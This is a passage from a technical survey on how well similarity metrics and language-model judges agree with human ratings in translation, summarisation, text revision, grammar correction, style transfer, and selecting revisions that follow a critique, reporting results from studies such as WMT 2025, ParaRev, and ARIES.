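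| GPT-4.1 | Language-model judge without a reference | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | Language-model judge without a reference | 0.352 | 0.833 |

The language models led at the system level, but the three best metrics at the segment level were simple comparisons with a reference. chrF came second, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly below a sentinel. This is the best recent evidence in favour of similarity scores, and it comes from comparing outputs for the same input. Ties alone don't explain the result. The source-only sentinel, which scores all outputs for the same input equally, got 0.193, so people rated only about 19% of the pairs as equal. Ordering the pairs at random would have scored about 0.40.

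Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis and suggest several possible causes. The organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate and used longer segments, of roughly 100 words, which left fewer segments per language pair. They also included more languages, with a wider spread of quality. The spread matters because metrics look better when some outputs are bad, as happened with Galen.

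Some translation systems had also been tuned to score well on COMET and similar metrics. Leaving those systems out raised COMET-22's system-level agreement from 0.709 to 0.770 but hardly changed chrF's. Tuning therefore explains part of the trained metrics' weakness, at least for comparing systems.

Two features of the test may have favoured chrF over the language models. The organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from each other as measured by chrF, so chrF probably had unusually large differences to work with. The accuracy measure may also have penalised the language models for giving tied scores. Deutsch and colleagues report that a GPT-4 judge tied between 47% and 70% of pairs in the 2022 data. Tie calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but cannot remove them, so a judge that ties this often would lose a lot of accuracy in a year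 when human raters gave few ties. Averages over many segments rarely tie, which may help explain why the same models did well at the system level.

The human ratings could also be part of the explanation. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, mention chrF's success among several puzzling results that led them to test WMT's rating procedure. They assembled Korean documents from segments by different translation systems, which made the style and wording inconsistent. Professional translators gave these documents an average of 86.9 out of 100 and coherent documents 86.1, though raters picked the coherent passage 87% of the time when asked directly which of two read like the work of one translator. A judge that noticed such problems would therefore not agree any better with these scores.

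Even in 2025, chrF had weaknesses that its average doesn't show. It was poor at detecting Serbian translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, many of which were in the wrong script. With the best cut-off for each metric, chrF achieved an F1 of 17%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human annotator. The similarity metrics also depended on good references. The system-level agreement of chrF with human judges was 0.15 lower for language pairs where the reference ranked well below the best machine translations than for pairs where the reference ranked first. For GPT-4.1, the difference was only 0.03.

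Language models led again in the 2026 competition. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces its results for eight translation directions, using a version of pairwise difference correlation as the segment-level measure. Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted to score translations without a reference, reached 0.736, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22, 0.601 for chrF and 0.496 for BERTScore. chrF did respectably for such a simple formula, though it fell well short of the best judge. An evaluator based on Llama 3.3, an older and smaller language model, reached only 0.510, so a language-model judge is not automatically better than chrF's character matching. Both the models and the measure had changed since 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the reversal comes from better judges.

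The same team also measured how hard the task is for people. Ten professional annotators each scored three translations of 217 texts, and experts then revised and averaged the scores to create a standard. When comparing two translations of the same text, annotators agreed with the standard 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator 61.3%, even though the standard was built from their own scores. One person's preference between two similar outputs is therefore an unreliable target, and a metric could look poor partly because the ratings are noisy.

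A metric that agrees only weakly with people can still reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare two systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) have people rate a small sample of outputs, score a much larger number with the metric, and use the sample to correct the metric's bias. The share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences on the same segments. A correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5 saves about 25%, because the human sample reveals when the metric tends to score worse outputs higher. A program that keeps the revision with the highest similarity has no such sample, so with a negative correlation it would tend to keep the worse revisions.

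### Summaries and open-ended answers

Summarisation is closer to the critique experiments, and its best-known test set is SummEval, published in 2021. It contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles, with separate human ratings for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Many later papers report a metric's correlation with these ratings as if it were a single property of the metric.

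How well a metric agrees with human judges depends on how agreement is calculated. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculated it in twelve ways, combining four ways of grouping the scores with three correlation formulas, for 32 metrics that included ROUGE, BERTScore and GPT-4 judges. On SummEval, no two of the twelve measures ranked the metrics the same way, and the rankings differed most when the grouping changed. Results were similar on data from dialogue, story writing and other tasks. So if a paper reports a high correlation for summaries without naming the grouping, readers can't tell whether the metric can choose between two summaries of the same article.

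Gao and colleagues nevertheless favoured the pooled Pearson correlation because it separated metrics best and ranked them most consistently when they split the data in half. Those advantages are useful for producing a stable ranking of metrics, but a measure can be stable and still reward the wrong thing, as the source-only sentinel showed in translation. Within-item agreement is the relevant figure for choosing among revisions, even if it is noisier.

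In open-ended tasks, one reference also covers only a few of the possible good answers. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann reported in 2024 that ROUGE-L agreed very well with human ratings of answers to instructions for English tasks with short expected answers, but was unreliable for free-form text. Summaries and revisions can be worded in many more ways than a one-word answer. A critique such as "explain why he left", for example, allows many good responses.

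### From references to critiques

All these results concern similarity to a reference. An output identical to its reference is as good as the reference, so a higher score means, at least in principle, that the output is closer to a right answer. This does not hold for critiques, because an output identical to the critique "Mention that his sister apologised" would also get the maximum score but would not be a summary. Good revisions have a middling similarity to the critique, at a level that depends on how the critic phrased the request, and scores above that level may come from losing other content.

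A reference also covers the whole text, so a translation that drops a sentence overlaps less with it. When ROUGE compared summaries with the critique instead, the summary that had lost most of the story scored highest. chrF agreed less with human judges when the references were weaker, even though those references were still complete professional translations. Agreement may fall further with a critique, which often describes a fault and may contain none of the wanted text.

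Most of the overlap with a reference is the same for every candidate, whereas a critique mostly describes what should change. Similarity to a critique that names a missing fact in plain words might therefore separate revisions of one draft better than similarity to a reference. The reference experiments cannot test this, because their human raters judged the quality of the output and nobody had asked for a particular change.

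Within-item agreement will probably be lower on average for critiques than for references, and vary more from one critique to the next. Studies of revised text, such as the one by Jourdan and colleagues on scientific writing, are closer to the critique case than studies of translation are. To test agreement directly, researchers would ask people to judge whether each of several revisions of the same draft made the requested change, then calculate pairwise accuracy separately for each draft, including ties.

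A test of these similarity scores would also need sentinels, which are baseline scores that lack the information needed to judge whether a revision followed its critique. One sentinel could score revisions by length alone, and another by similarity to a critique of a different summary. If similarity to the mismatched critique identified successful revisions as often as similarity to the real one, the score would be measuring something other than whether the revision did what the critique asked.

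## Tests on revised text

A revision usually repeats most of its draft, which changes what a similarity score measures. Suppose the draft is "He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home", and the reference is a person's correction, "He resigned, quarrelled with his sister and moved home". An unedited copy of the draft still contains the error, but it shares eight words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.84. A revision that reads "After quitting his job and falling out with his sister, he went home to live" fixes the error but scores 0.50, because it also rewords the rest.

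Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2024) found the same effect on a large scale in *CASIMIR*. They collected successive versions of 15,646 scientific articles, had three models revise individual sentences, and scored the results against the authors' own later versions. As a control, they also scored the unedited draft sentences, which got 66.3 on BLEU and 74.2 on ROUGE-L. The best model results were lower, at 61.9 and 73.3, even though the researchers counted only the highest-scoring of several attempts for some sentences.

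### Scores that also use the draft

Two metrics try to correct for this by taking the draft into account. SARI comes from text simplification. It checks separately which words a revision added, kept and deleted:

> SARI = (F1 of added words + F1 of kept words + precision of deleted words) / 3

An added word counts as correct if the reference added it too, and the same goes for kept and deleted words. The full score also does this for sequences of two, three and four words and averages the results.

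GLEU comes from grammar correction and modifies BLEU's precision:

> precision = (sequences shared with the reference − sequences shared with the draft but not with the reference) / all sequences in the revision

GLEU's subtraction penalises errors that the revision left in place. According to the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), this generally makes GLEU better than BLEU at telling a valid correction from an unchanged copy.

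Here are the single-word versions of the scores for three revisions of the example:

| Revision | ROUGE-1 | SARI | GLEU precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 0.84 | 0.30 or 0.63 | 0.60 |
| He quit, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| After quitting his job and falling out with his sister, he went home to live. | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

GLEU lowers the copy's score from its ordinary precision of 0.80 to 0.60. The penalty is larger for longer sequences because one wrong word affects every sequence that contains it. For four-word sequences, the copy's precision drops from 4/7 to 1/7. But neither metric gives credit for different words with the same meaning. The added word "quit" gets no credit because the reference has "resigned", and the freely reworded sentence gets the lowest GLEU precision of the three.

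The copy has two SARI scores because it deletes nothing, which makes its deletion precision zero divided by zero. The original program counts this as 0, and a popular version distributed by Hugging Face counts it as 1. That choice decides whether the copy ranks above or below the reworded sentence. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) warns that the two versions can give significantly different scores, and that the track's organisers knew of evidence of agreement with human judges only for the original.

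### Six models and an unedited copy

The 2025 study of scientific writing by Jourdan and colleagues is the most direct test of these metrics on revisions that follow an instruction. It uses 258 paragraphs from a dataset that *ParaRev* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each paragraph comes with its authors' revision and two instructions for revising it, which gives 516 tasks. The instructions resemble critiques that state the requested change directly. The authors' revision is the reference for both instructions, so it cannot show which one a model was supposed to follow.

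Six models from 2023 and 2024 carried out the tasks. Five were general-purpose language models, and the sixth, CoEdIT-XL, was a smaller model trained to edit sentences. The researchers prompted the models to change only what the instruction requested. Three professors and seven PhD students then compared 1,548 pairs of revisions. For each pair, they judged whether each revision addressed the instruction and was acceptable, and which one they would rather put in their own paper. If they preferred neither but only one was acceptable or addressed the instruction, the researchers counted that one as preferred. The remaining 14.5% of pairs were ties.

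Two people judged 129 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.54 on whether a revision addressed the instruction and 0.55 on whether it was acceptable. It was only 0.33 on preference, which suggests that people's preferences are a noisy measure here, as they are in translation.

The last column below gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's revision.

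| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SARI | GLEU | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 66.0 | 78.3 | 96.0 | 60.6 | 25.8 | not compared |
| CoEdIT-XL | 50.2 | 67.5 | 93.9 | 39.6 | 23.8 | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 50.8 | 92.1 | 31.6 | 15.4 | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7 | 62.1 | 93.5 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.8 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 42.7 | 30.3 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7 | 69.5 | 94.8 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 52% |
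| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 68.2 | 94.5 | 43.5 | 31.4 | 58% |

The unedited copy scored higher than every model on METEOR, another word-matching metric, and on every other similarity metric except GLEU. CoEdIT-XL almost never won a comparison, yet its BLEU score was higher than GPT-4o's. The researchers read its output and found that it mostly fixed grammar and typos, and sometimes deleted far too much.

The SARI result is probably due more to the software than to the metric's design. A copy adds and deletes nothing, so the original program gives it points only for the words it keeps, up to a maximum of 33.3. A score of 60.6 means that the software gave credit for empty edits. If it gave full marks for deleting nothing, as the Hugging Face version does, the copy would have scored about 27 under the original program, below all six models. The BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore results don't depend on how empty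 edits are scored.

Jourdan and colleagues also compared the scores with Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The table shows how each metric correlates with closeness, defined as the negative of this distance.

| Metric | Closeness to the draft | Closeness to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.59 | 0.67 |
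| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SARI | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.35 | 0.52 |

They conclude that the metrics penalise substantial revision, but the effect seems to be indirect. Closeness to the reference and closeness to the draft correlate at 0.88, because the authors' own revisions stay near their drafts. These figures imply that, among revisions equally close to the reference, ROUGE-L has almost no correlation with closeness to the draft, while GLEU's correlation is about −0.27. So ROUGE-L rewards closeness to the reference rather than penalising editing as such, and the easiest way to stay close is to leave the draft alone. GLEU's penalty for uncorrected text works against this.

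### Agreement with people's choices

The next table shows how often each method agreed with people about a pair, counting ties. Five of the language models also judged the revisions. In one version they saw both revisions and chose between them, and in the other they graded each revision separately from 1 to 5. ParaPLUIE calculates a score from how likely a small language model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the draft and the revision are paraphrases.

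| Method | Compares the revision with | Pairwise accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | nothing | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| ROUGE-L | reference | 0.414 | −0.013 |
| Language models, grading | draft and instruction | 0.436 | 0.181 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.445 | 0.034 |
| SARI | draft and reference | 0.465 | 0.071 |
| GLEU | draft and reference | 0.504 | 0.138 |
| ParaPLUIE | draft | 0.551 | 0.218 |
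| Language models, choosing | draft, instruction and the other revision | 0.564 | 0.247 |

The random baseline makes the similarity metrics look better than they are. It labels a third of pairs as ties, but people called only 14.5% of pairs ties. Choosing one of the two revisions at random, with no ties, would score about 0.43, which is better than ROUGE-L and slightly worse than BERTScore.

CoEdIT-XL makes the comparison easier in another way. It appeared in a third of the pairs and lost 424 of those 516 comparisons. A rule that always rejects CoEdIT-XL and chooses at random in every other pair would score 0.56, about as good as ParaPLUIE or the judges. Much of the advantage of ParaPLUIE and the judges could come from recognising one model's failures, which is little evidence that they can choose among twenty revisions by one competent model.

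ParaPLUIE came close to the judges' accuracy without receiving the instruction. It can only check whether the revision preserved the draft's meaning, so its success suggests that people's overall preferences depended heavily on avoiding damage to that meaning. It also suggests that overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a method can detect that a revision followed its instruction. ParaPLUIE processed the dataset in 11 minutes, while Mistral 7B needed 82 minutes to choose between the revisions on the same kind of hardware.

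Splitting the pairs by difficulty separates following the instruction from general quality. In 530 pairs, only one of the two revisions addressed the instruction. On these pairs, the language-model judges agreed with people 82.1% of the time, and the similarity metrics, which don't take the instruction as input, did worse. In another 214 pairs, both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable. Here similarity to the reference did better than the judges, possibly because the reference shows what kind of revision the authors had in mind. Giving the judges the same reference hardly changed their overall accuracy (0.564 without it, 0.563 with it). In the remaining 575 pairs, both revisions were acceptable but people preferred one, and every method did poorly.

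GLEU and SARI also matched or beat the judges on deletion tasks, since the reference shows what the authors removed. When a critic asks for a deletion, however, the critique contains the unwanted words. The study did not measure similarity between a revision and its instruction.

The judges may themselves be biased towards larger edits. The table gives the mean number of characters each model changed and how often people and the judges preferred its revisions.

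| Model | Characters changed | People | Judges, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 175 | 52% | 51% |
| CoEdIT-XL | 191 | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 197 | 58% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 235 | 54% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 270 | 46% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 343 | 43% | 65% |

Leaving out CoEdIT-XL, the judges tended to prefer models that edited more, while people mostly preferred models that edited less. Five models are too few to show that the size of the edits caused this. But the prompt ruled out unrequested changes, so people had good reason to prefer models that edited less, and a metric that rewards small edits will sometimes be right. Some of the judges were also weak. Mistral 7B chose whichever revision came first in 82% of pairs. Newer judges may be less inclined to favor heavier editing or the revision that comes first.

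### Grammar, simplification and style

Metrics for grammar correction show the same difficulty with extensive rewriting. In *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) tested metrics against SEEDA, a set of human comparisons between corrected sentences. Across twelve correction systems, GLEU correlated at 0.886 with the human ranking. Adding two sets of freer, more fluent corrections reduced this to 0.155. The correlation for ERRANT, which compares individual edits with those in a reference, fell from 0.545 to −0.591.

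Those correlations come from only twelve or fourteen points, and they can be unstable. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, made the same comparison and got 0.243 for GLEU before the addition and 0.542 after it, a change in the opposite direction. They also tested the metrics on pairs of corrections of the same sentence. When both corrections came from traditional systems, GLEU matched human judgments on 54.4% of pairs and BERTScore on 49.4%. When both came from systems that rewrite more freely, the figures fell to 41.9% and 35.5%. The researchers' own evaluator, which they trained to compare corrections without a reference, fell only from 61.0% to 58.3%.

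A correction that differs from the reference is often just as good. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 cases in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o had made different edits from the reference. Two language models judged each case, and people settled their disagreements. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases and the reference in 26%, and rated the two equal in 38%.

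Simplification researchers still use SARI despite similar doubts. *SimpCue* (2026) treats it as the primary metric but interprets it cautiously. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier work found that such metrics correlated negatively with human ratings of simplicity on some datasets.

Style transfer, which means rewriting a text in a different style, such as a more polite or formal one, provides a clearer test. Researchers often measure whether a rewrite kept the content by its similarity to the original, but the requested change in style also lowers that similarity. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* that, for English sentiment transfer, cosine similarity between original and rewrite correlated at 0.54 with ratings of content preservation and at −0.55 with ratings of the style change.

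Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test set of 500 rewrites to separate changes in style from changes in content. For each original, one rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and the other stays closer to the original wording but introduces an error. In one example, the original headline is about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president. In the first rewrite, the two presidents strengthen ties over lunch, and in the second, the Chinese president has lunch with the Brazilian first lady. The table gives correlations with human ratings of content preservation.

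| Method | Ordinary system outputs | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with the original | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine with the original | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore with the original | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On ordinary outputs, BERTScore looked slightly better than the judge. Pauli and colleagues suggest that successful outputs there stayed close to the original, so similarity scores matched human judgments by coincidence. A filter for revisions has to handle cases like those in the test set, where one candidate makes the large change requested in the critique and another makes a small change that damages the text.

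A similarity score that correlates poorly with human ratings can still be useful after it is fitted to them. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected human ratings of rewrites in ten languages. One embedding similarity had an average correlation of only 0.07 with ratings of style, compared with 0.39 for one of the better language-model judges, partly because its correlation was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese. The researchers then fitted each metric to the human ratings, separately for each language. After fitting, the embedding score covered 43% of the distance between always guessing the average rating and predicting as well as a human annotator, more than any single judge did. But fitting requires human ratings of the same kind of text, which are not available to a program that simply keeps the most similar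 revision.

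## Direct tests of similarity between critique and revision

Few studies have scored the similarity between revisions and critiques and then checked the scores against human judgment. The main ones date from 2022 and 2023 and used the language models and embeddings of that time. Two experiments on Reddit summaries used similarity to choose one of several revisions. A study of scientific papers used it to match the authors' edits to the review comments they addressed.

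### The 2022 summarisation experiment

When Scheurer and colleagues ran their first experiment, models often failed to follow even a simple critique, so choosing among revisions mattered. In a warm-up test, the researchers told models to remove up to three named words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and smaller versions did so less than 9% of the time.

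The main experiment compared four summaries of each of 100 Reddit posts: the one of twenty revisions that was most similar to the critique, a revision picked at random from the same twenty, a revision written without a critique, and the Reddit user's own summary. Two of the researchers, neither of whom had written critiques, ranked the summaries of each post by quality. A tie counted as half a win.

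The judges preferred the revision chosen by similarity over the unrevised summary 67.0% of the time. The figure was 60.5% for a randomly chosen revision written with the critique, 50.3% for a revision written without one and 60.8% for the Reddit user's own summary. Choosing by similarity rather than at random thus added 6.5 percentage points. Each of these two figures has a standard error of about 3 points, so if their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 4.3 points and could well be due to chance. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because the judges ranked both kinds of revision for the same posts, but the paper does not report a standard error for the difference.

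One of the researchers also checked whether the revisions addressed the critiques. Revisions chosen by similarity addressed at least one point of the critique 72.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% for revisions written without the critique. This gap is weak evidence about similarity, because the groups differed both in whether they had the critique and in whether they went through selection. A fair comparison would use randomly chosen revisions that were also written with the critique. According to the paper, revisions typically incorporated the critique, "especially" when they were chosen by similarity, but it gives the rate for random choice only as a bar in a chart. The 15.0% is also low partly because the model often returned an exact copy of its draft when it had no critique.

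The paper's examples give some idea of what similarity achieved. In one post, a woman's boyfriend had invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. The critic wanted the summary to say that the couple had not yet talked about a future together and that she could not be with her own mother that day. The revision with the highest similarity includes both points. The random revision garbles the first, omits the second and adds a recommendation that she go. However, the chosen revision drops her question about whether the visit came too soon.

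In another example, the critic wanted a summary to mention that a couple had been together for seven months, that the man was not passionate and did not want sex, and that the woman was frustrated and thought she was in love. The revision with the highest similarity and the random revision both add her frustration, but the one with the highest similarity leaves out nearly everything else. Both would count as successes if addressing one point is enough, so the 72.0% figure includes revisions that ignored most of the critique.

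The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions. On new posts, one researcher preferred this model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on unrevised summaries. They did not fine-tune a model on randomly chosen revisions, so the improvement could come entirely from the critiques rather than from the selection.

### The 2023 test against random choice

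A year later, Scheurer and colleagues tested the selection step directly. They hired 31 annotators through a data-labelling company and had the model write five revisions per summary. On 200 posts, they compared several ways of choosing among the five. Annotators ranked the revisions by quality, and the researchers calculated how often each method's choice beat a random one. A method with no useful information would score 50%.

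| Way of choosing among five revisions | Wins against a random choice |
|---|---|
| Longest revision | 65.0% |
| OPT-13B, trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 63.3% |
| GPT-3, trained on the same comparisons | 61.8% |
| Language model answering yes/no questions | 56.0% |
| Highest embedding similarity to the critique | 48.3% |

The standard errors range from 2.7 to 3.0 points, so the similarity result is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a gain of about 4 points and provides no evidence that the method helped.

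For the yes/no method, Scheurer and colleagues asked a version of InstructGPT whether each revision was an improvement that incorporated the critique, and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". They averaged this probability over five wordings of the question. Individually, the wordings scored between 50.0% and 58.0%, where 50% is chance. The average is two standard errors above 50%, so the method probably, though not certainly, did better than chance. They used it for the rest of the study.

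Keeping the longest revision beat both methods that used the critique, and did as well as models trained on thousands of human judgments. This is probably because the drafts were too short. They averaged 29 tokens, while the ideal summaries that annotators wrote averaged 41, and most critiques pointed out missing information. A longer revision of such a draft is usually better, whatever the critic asked for.

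The test was limited because it measured quality, not whether a revision followed its critique. The printed instructions for ranking summaries give annotators the post and the summaries but don't mention a critique. Similarity might still have picked revisions that made the requested change more often than chance, even if those revisions were no better overall.

The 2023 study measured whether revisions followed the critique, but only for revisions chosen by the yes/no method. Crowd workers judged whether a summary addressed the most important point of the critique, and others ranked the same kinds of summary by quality.

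| Summary | Addressed the main point | Preferred to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without the critique | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Revised with the critique, chosen at random | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revised with the critique, chosen by yes/no questions | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Written by an annotator | 74.0% | 83.2% |

The critique raised the share of revisions that addressed its main point by 19 percentage points, but raised the preference for the revisions by only 4.5. A selection method could therefore get much better at finding revisions that followed the critique and still show only a small gain in a quality ranking. The yes/no method raised the share that addressed the main point by 8 points and the preference by 5, which suggests that it measured general quality as well as whether a revision followed the critique.

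In the first row, the model fixed the critic's main complaint in nearly a third of cases without having received it. Even a perfect check for the requested change would wrongly count these revisions as following the critique.

The last row shows how noisy such judgments are. The same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for each post, yet crowd workers found the critique's main point in only 74.0% of those summaries.

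### Why the two results differed

Scheurer and colleagues attribute the change to the critiques, which in 2023 came from a larger and more varied group of writers who could phrase them however they liked. If similarity scores work only when critiques describe the wanted text, which the 2022 guidelines encouraged, freer wording would make the scores less reliable.

The critiques also became much shorter. The first three printed in the 2022 paper are about 70 to 110 words long and list several things to add. In 2023, the instructions were to give the single most important shortcoming as briefly as possible, and the critiques averaged roughly 15 words (20 tokens). When a critique lists many missing facts, revisions can differ in how many they include, and a similarity score can pick up those differences. When it makes a single request, most of the five revisions may do equally well, so the score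 would rank them by irrelevant differences. This explanation is compatible with the researchers' own, and the two experiments cannot distinguish between them.

The number of candidates also fell from twenty to five. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five is 1.16 above it. Selecting by the same score would then give about 60% as much benefit with five candidates as with twenty. That could shrink a gain but would not remove it, and the five revisions differed enough in quality for three other kinds of selection to beat chance.

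Chance may account for the rest. The 2022 gain was one and a half standard errors from zero on the cautious calculation, and the 2023 result doesn't rule out a small gain, so both experiments could be consistent with a weak effect or with none. They also used different judges and prompts, and the 2022 figures are win rates against the draft, while the 2023 figures are win rates against a random revision.

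Another result from 2023 suggests that more had changed than one score's performance. In 2022, fine-tuning on 100 selected revisions produced a model that beat InstructGPT. In 2023, fine-tuning on 100 revisions selected with the yes/no method produced a model that did worse than InstructGPT, even though the selection method seemed to work.

### Matching review comments to edits

In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) tested similarity on a different problem. A program receives a comment from a peer review and a list of all the changes between two versions of a scientific paper, and has to find the changes that the authors made in response to the comment. Each change, or edit, is either a paragraph before and after revision or a paragraph that the authors added or deleted.

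An expert matched 196 comments from 42 reviews to edits. The expert could also read the authors' replies to the reviewers, in which authors often state what they changed and where. The correct answers therefore depend on why the authors made an edit, whereas the quality rankings of Reddit summaries did not. Only 85 of the comments led to visible edits, with an average of 2.1 edits each. The authors answered many of the other comments only in their replies. True matches made up 1.7% of all possible pairs of a comment and an edit.

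The table gives each method's precision (the share of its reported matches that were right), recall (the share of true matches it found) and F1, which combines the two, all out of 100. D'Arcy and colleagues pooled the pairs from all comments before calculating these, so the F1 is a micro-F1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8–2.7 |
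| SPECTER2 embeddings, no extra training | 8.1 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 6.6–14.7 |
| BM25 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 6.7–17.1 |
| SPECTER2 embeddings, trained on comments and edits | 17.0 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 16.0–27.4 |
| GPT-4, given many edits at once | 24.2 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 18.2–39.4 |
| Human expert | 65.6 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 54.9–81.0 |

Similarity clearly carries some information, since the matches BM25 returned were about seven times as likely to be right as a random pair. But it found only one in ten true matches, and seven of every eight matches it returned were wrong. The human expert, who saw only the comment and the list of changes and not the authors' replies, scored more than six times as high as BM25.

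The average word overlap between a comment and the edit that answers it was only 6.6%. To get around this, D'Arcy and colleagues had GPT-4 write an edit in response to each comment, then used BM25 to find real edits that resembled GPT-4's. Recall rose to 40.3 but precision fell to 4.6, giving an F1 of 8.3, no better than using the comment itself, possibly in part because GPT-4's edits often paraphrased the comment.

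Training helped more. SPECTER2 is a network that produces embeddings of scientific text, and its F1 doubled after training on 3,892 comments with automatically matched edits. For a comment c, an edit that answers it (x₊) and an edit from another paper (x₋), the training minimised

> loss = max(0, cosine(c, x₋) − cosine(c, x₊) + 0.5)

The loss reaches zero when the right edit is closer to the comment than the wrong one by at least 0.5. The improvement shows that embeddings can learn something about how requests relate to the changes that answer them, which ordinary training on neighbouring passages does not teach. But the improvement depended on the network, as DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model, reached only 10.8 after the same training. A version of DeBERTa that processed the comment and the edit together did no better, scoring 10.0.

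These scores don't directly measure how well similarity would choose among revisions. The task in *ARIES* is easier in one way, because the edits come from all over a paper and many concern a different subject from the comment, whereas twenty revisions of one summary all share a subject. It is also harder in one way. A program that keeps the best revision only has to rank candidates for one critique, but *ARIES* applied a single cut-off to the BM25 and embedding scores for all comments and counted every pair above it as a match. BM25 adds up a score for each word of the comment, so long comments can exceed the cut-off for many edits while short ones exceed it for none.

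An edit can also answer a comment without doing what the reviewer wanted. When one reviewer objected that a paper used too much of its data for training, the authors added a sentence saying that their split was standard. D'Arcy and colleagues judged that 68% of the authors' edits fully complied with the comment. The rest complied in part or defended the paper against the comment. *ARIES* therefore tests whether a method can find the response to a critique, even when that response does not fully make the requested change.

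### Where GPT-4 went wrong

D'Arcy and colleagues analyzed the errors of GPT-4, their best method that could process all kinds of edits, but published no such analysis for the similarity scores. One member of the team read 50 edits that GPT-4 had wrongly matched to a comment and sorted the mistakes into overlapping groups.

In 40% of cases, the edit shared a topic or some words with the comment but did not address it. The shared words were often in text that the authors had not changed. In 28%, GPT-4 missed which text was new. For example, if a reviewer asked for experiments on a particular dataset, GPT-4 might pick an edited paragraph that had already discussed the dataset before the edit. Another 28% came from GPT-4 listing too many consecutive edits, a fault specific to its output format, and 12% came from errors in extracting text from the PDFs.

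A similarity score is likely to make the first two kinds of mistake at least as often as GPT-4, because nothing in its calculation prevents them. BM25 compared the comment with the whole revised paragraph, including the unchanged sentences. GPT-4 confused old text with new even though its input marked additions and deletions in brackets.

GPT-4 also missed true matches when the comment and the edit used different language. For instance, it might not recognise that adding a link to the authors' code answers a request for implementation details. To measure this, D'Arcy and colleagues separated direct comments, which make clear what to do, from indirect ones such as "Only one dataset was used". They left out comments that had led to no edit, which makes these F1 scores higher than the earlier ones.

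| | Direct comments | Indirect comments | Edit fully complied | Edit complied partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.4 | 28.2 | 39.5 | 30.1 |
| Human expert | 78.6 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 77.3 |

Indirect comments were harder for both GPT-4 and the human expert, so part of the difficulty lies in the comments. Only GPT-4 did worse when the authors had not fully complied. The human expert apparently recognised a partial or dissenting answer as easily as a compliant one.

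Despite its low F1, BM25 was useful for ruling edits out. For the GPT-4 methods, D'Arcy and colleagues first ran BM25 with a cut-off low enough to keep over 90% of the true matches in their development data, and discarded the pairs that scored below it. This filtering saved time and money, and it is a much less demanding task than identifying the right edit.

### Later work with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the Reddit selection test with a current embedding model. The closest successor to *ARIES* is *Metag* (Sundar, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which matched 349 review comments on machine-learning papers to the changes that answered them. The papers averaged about 1,000 small changes each, of which about seven were relevant to a given comment.

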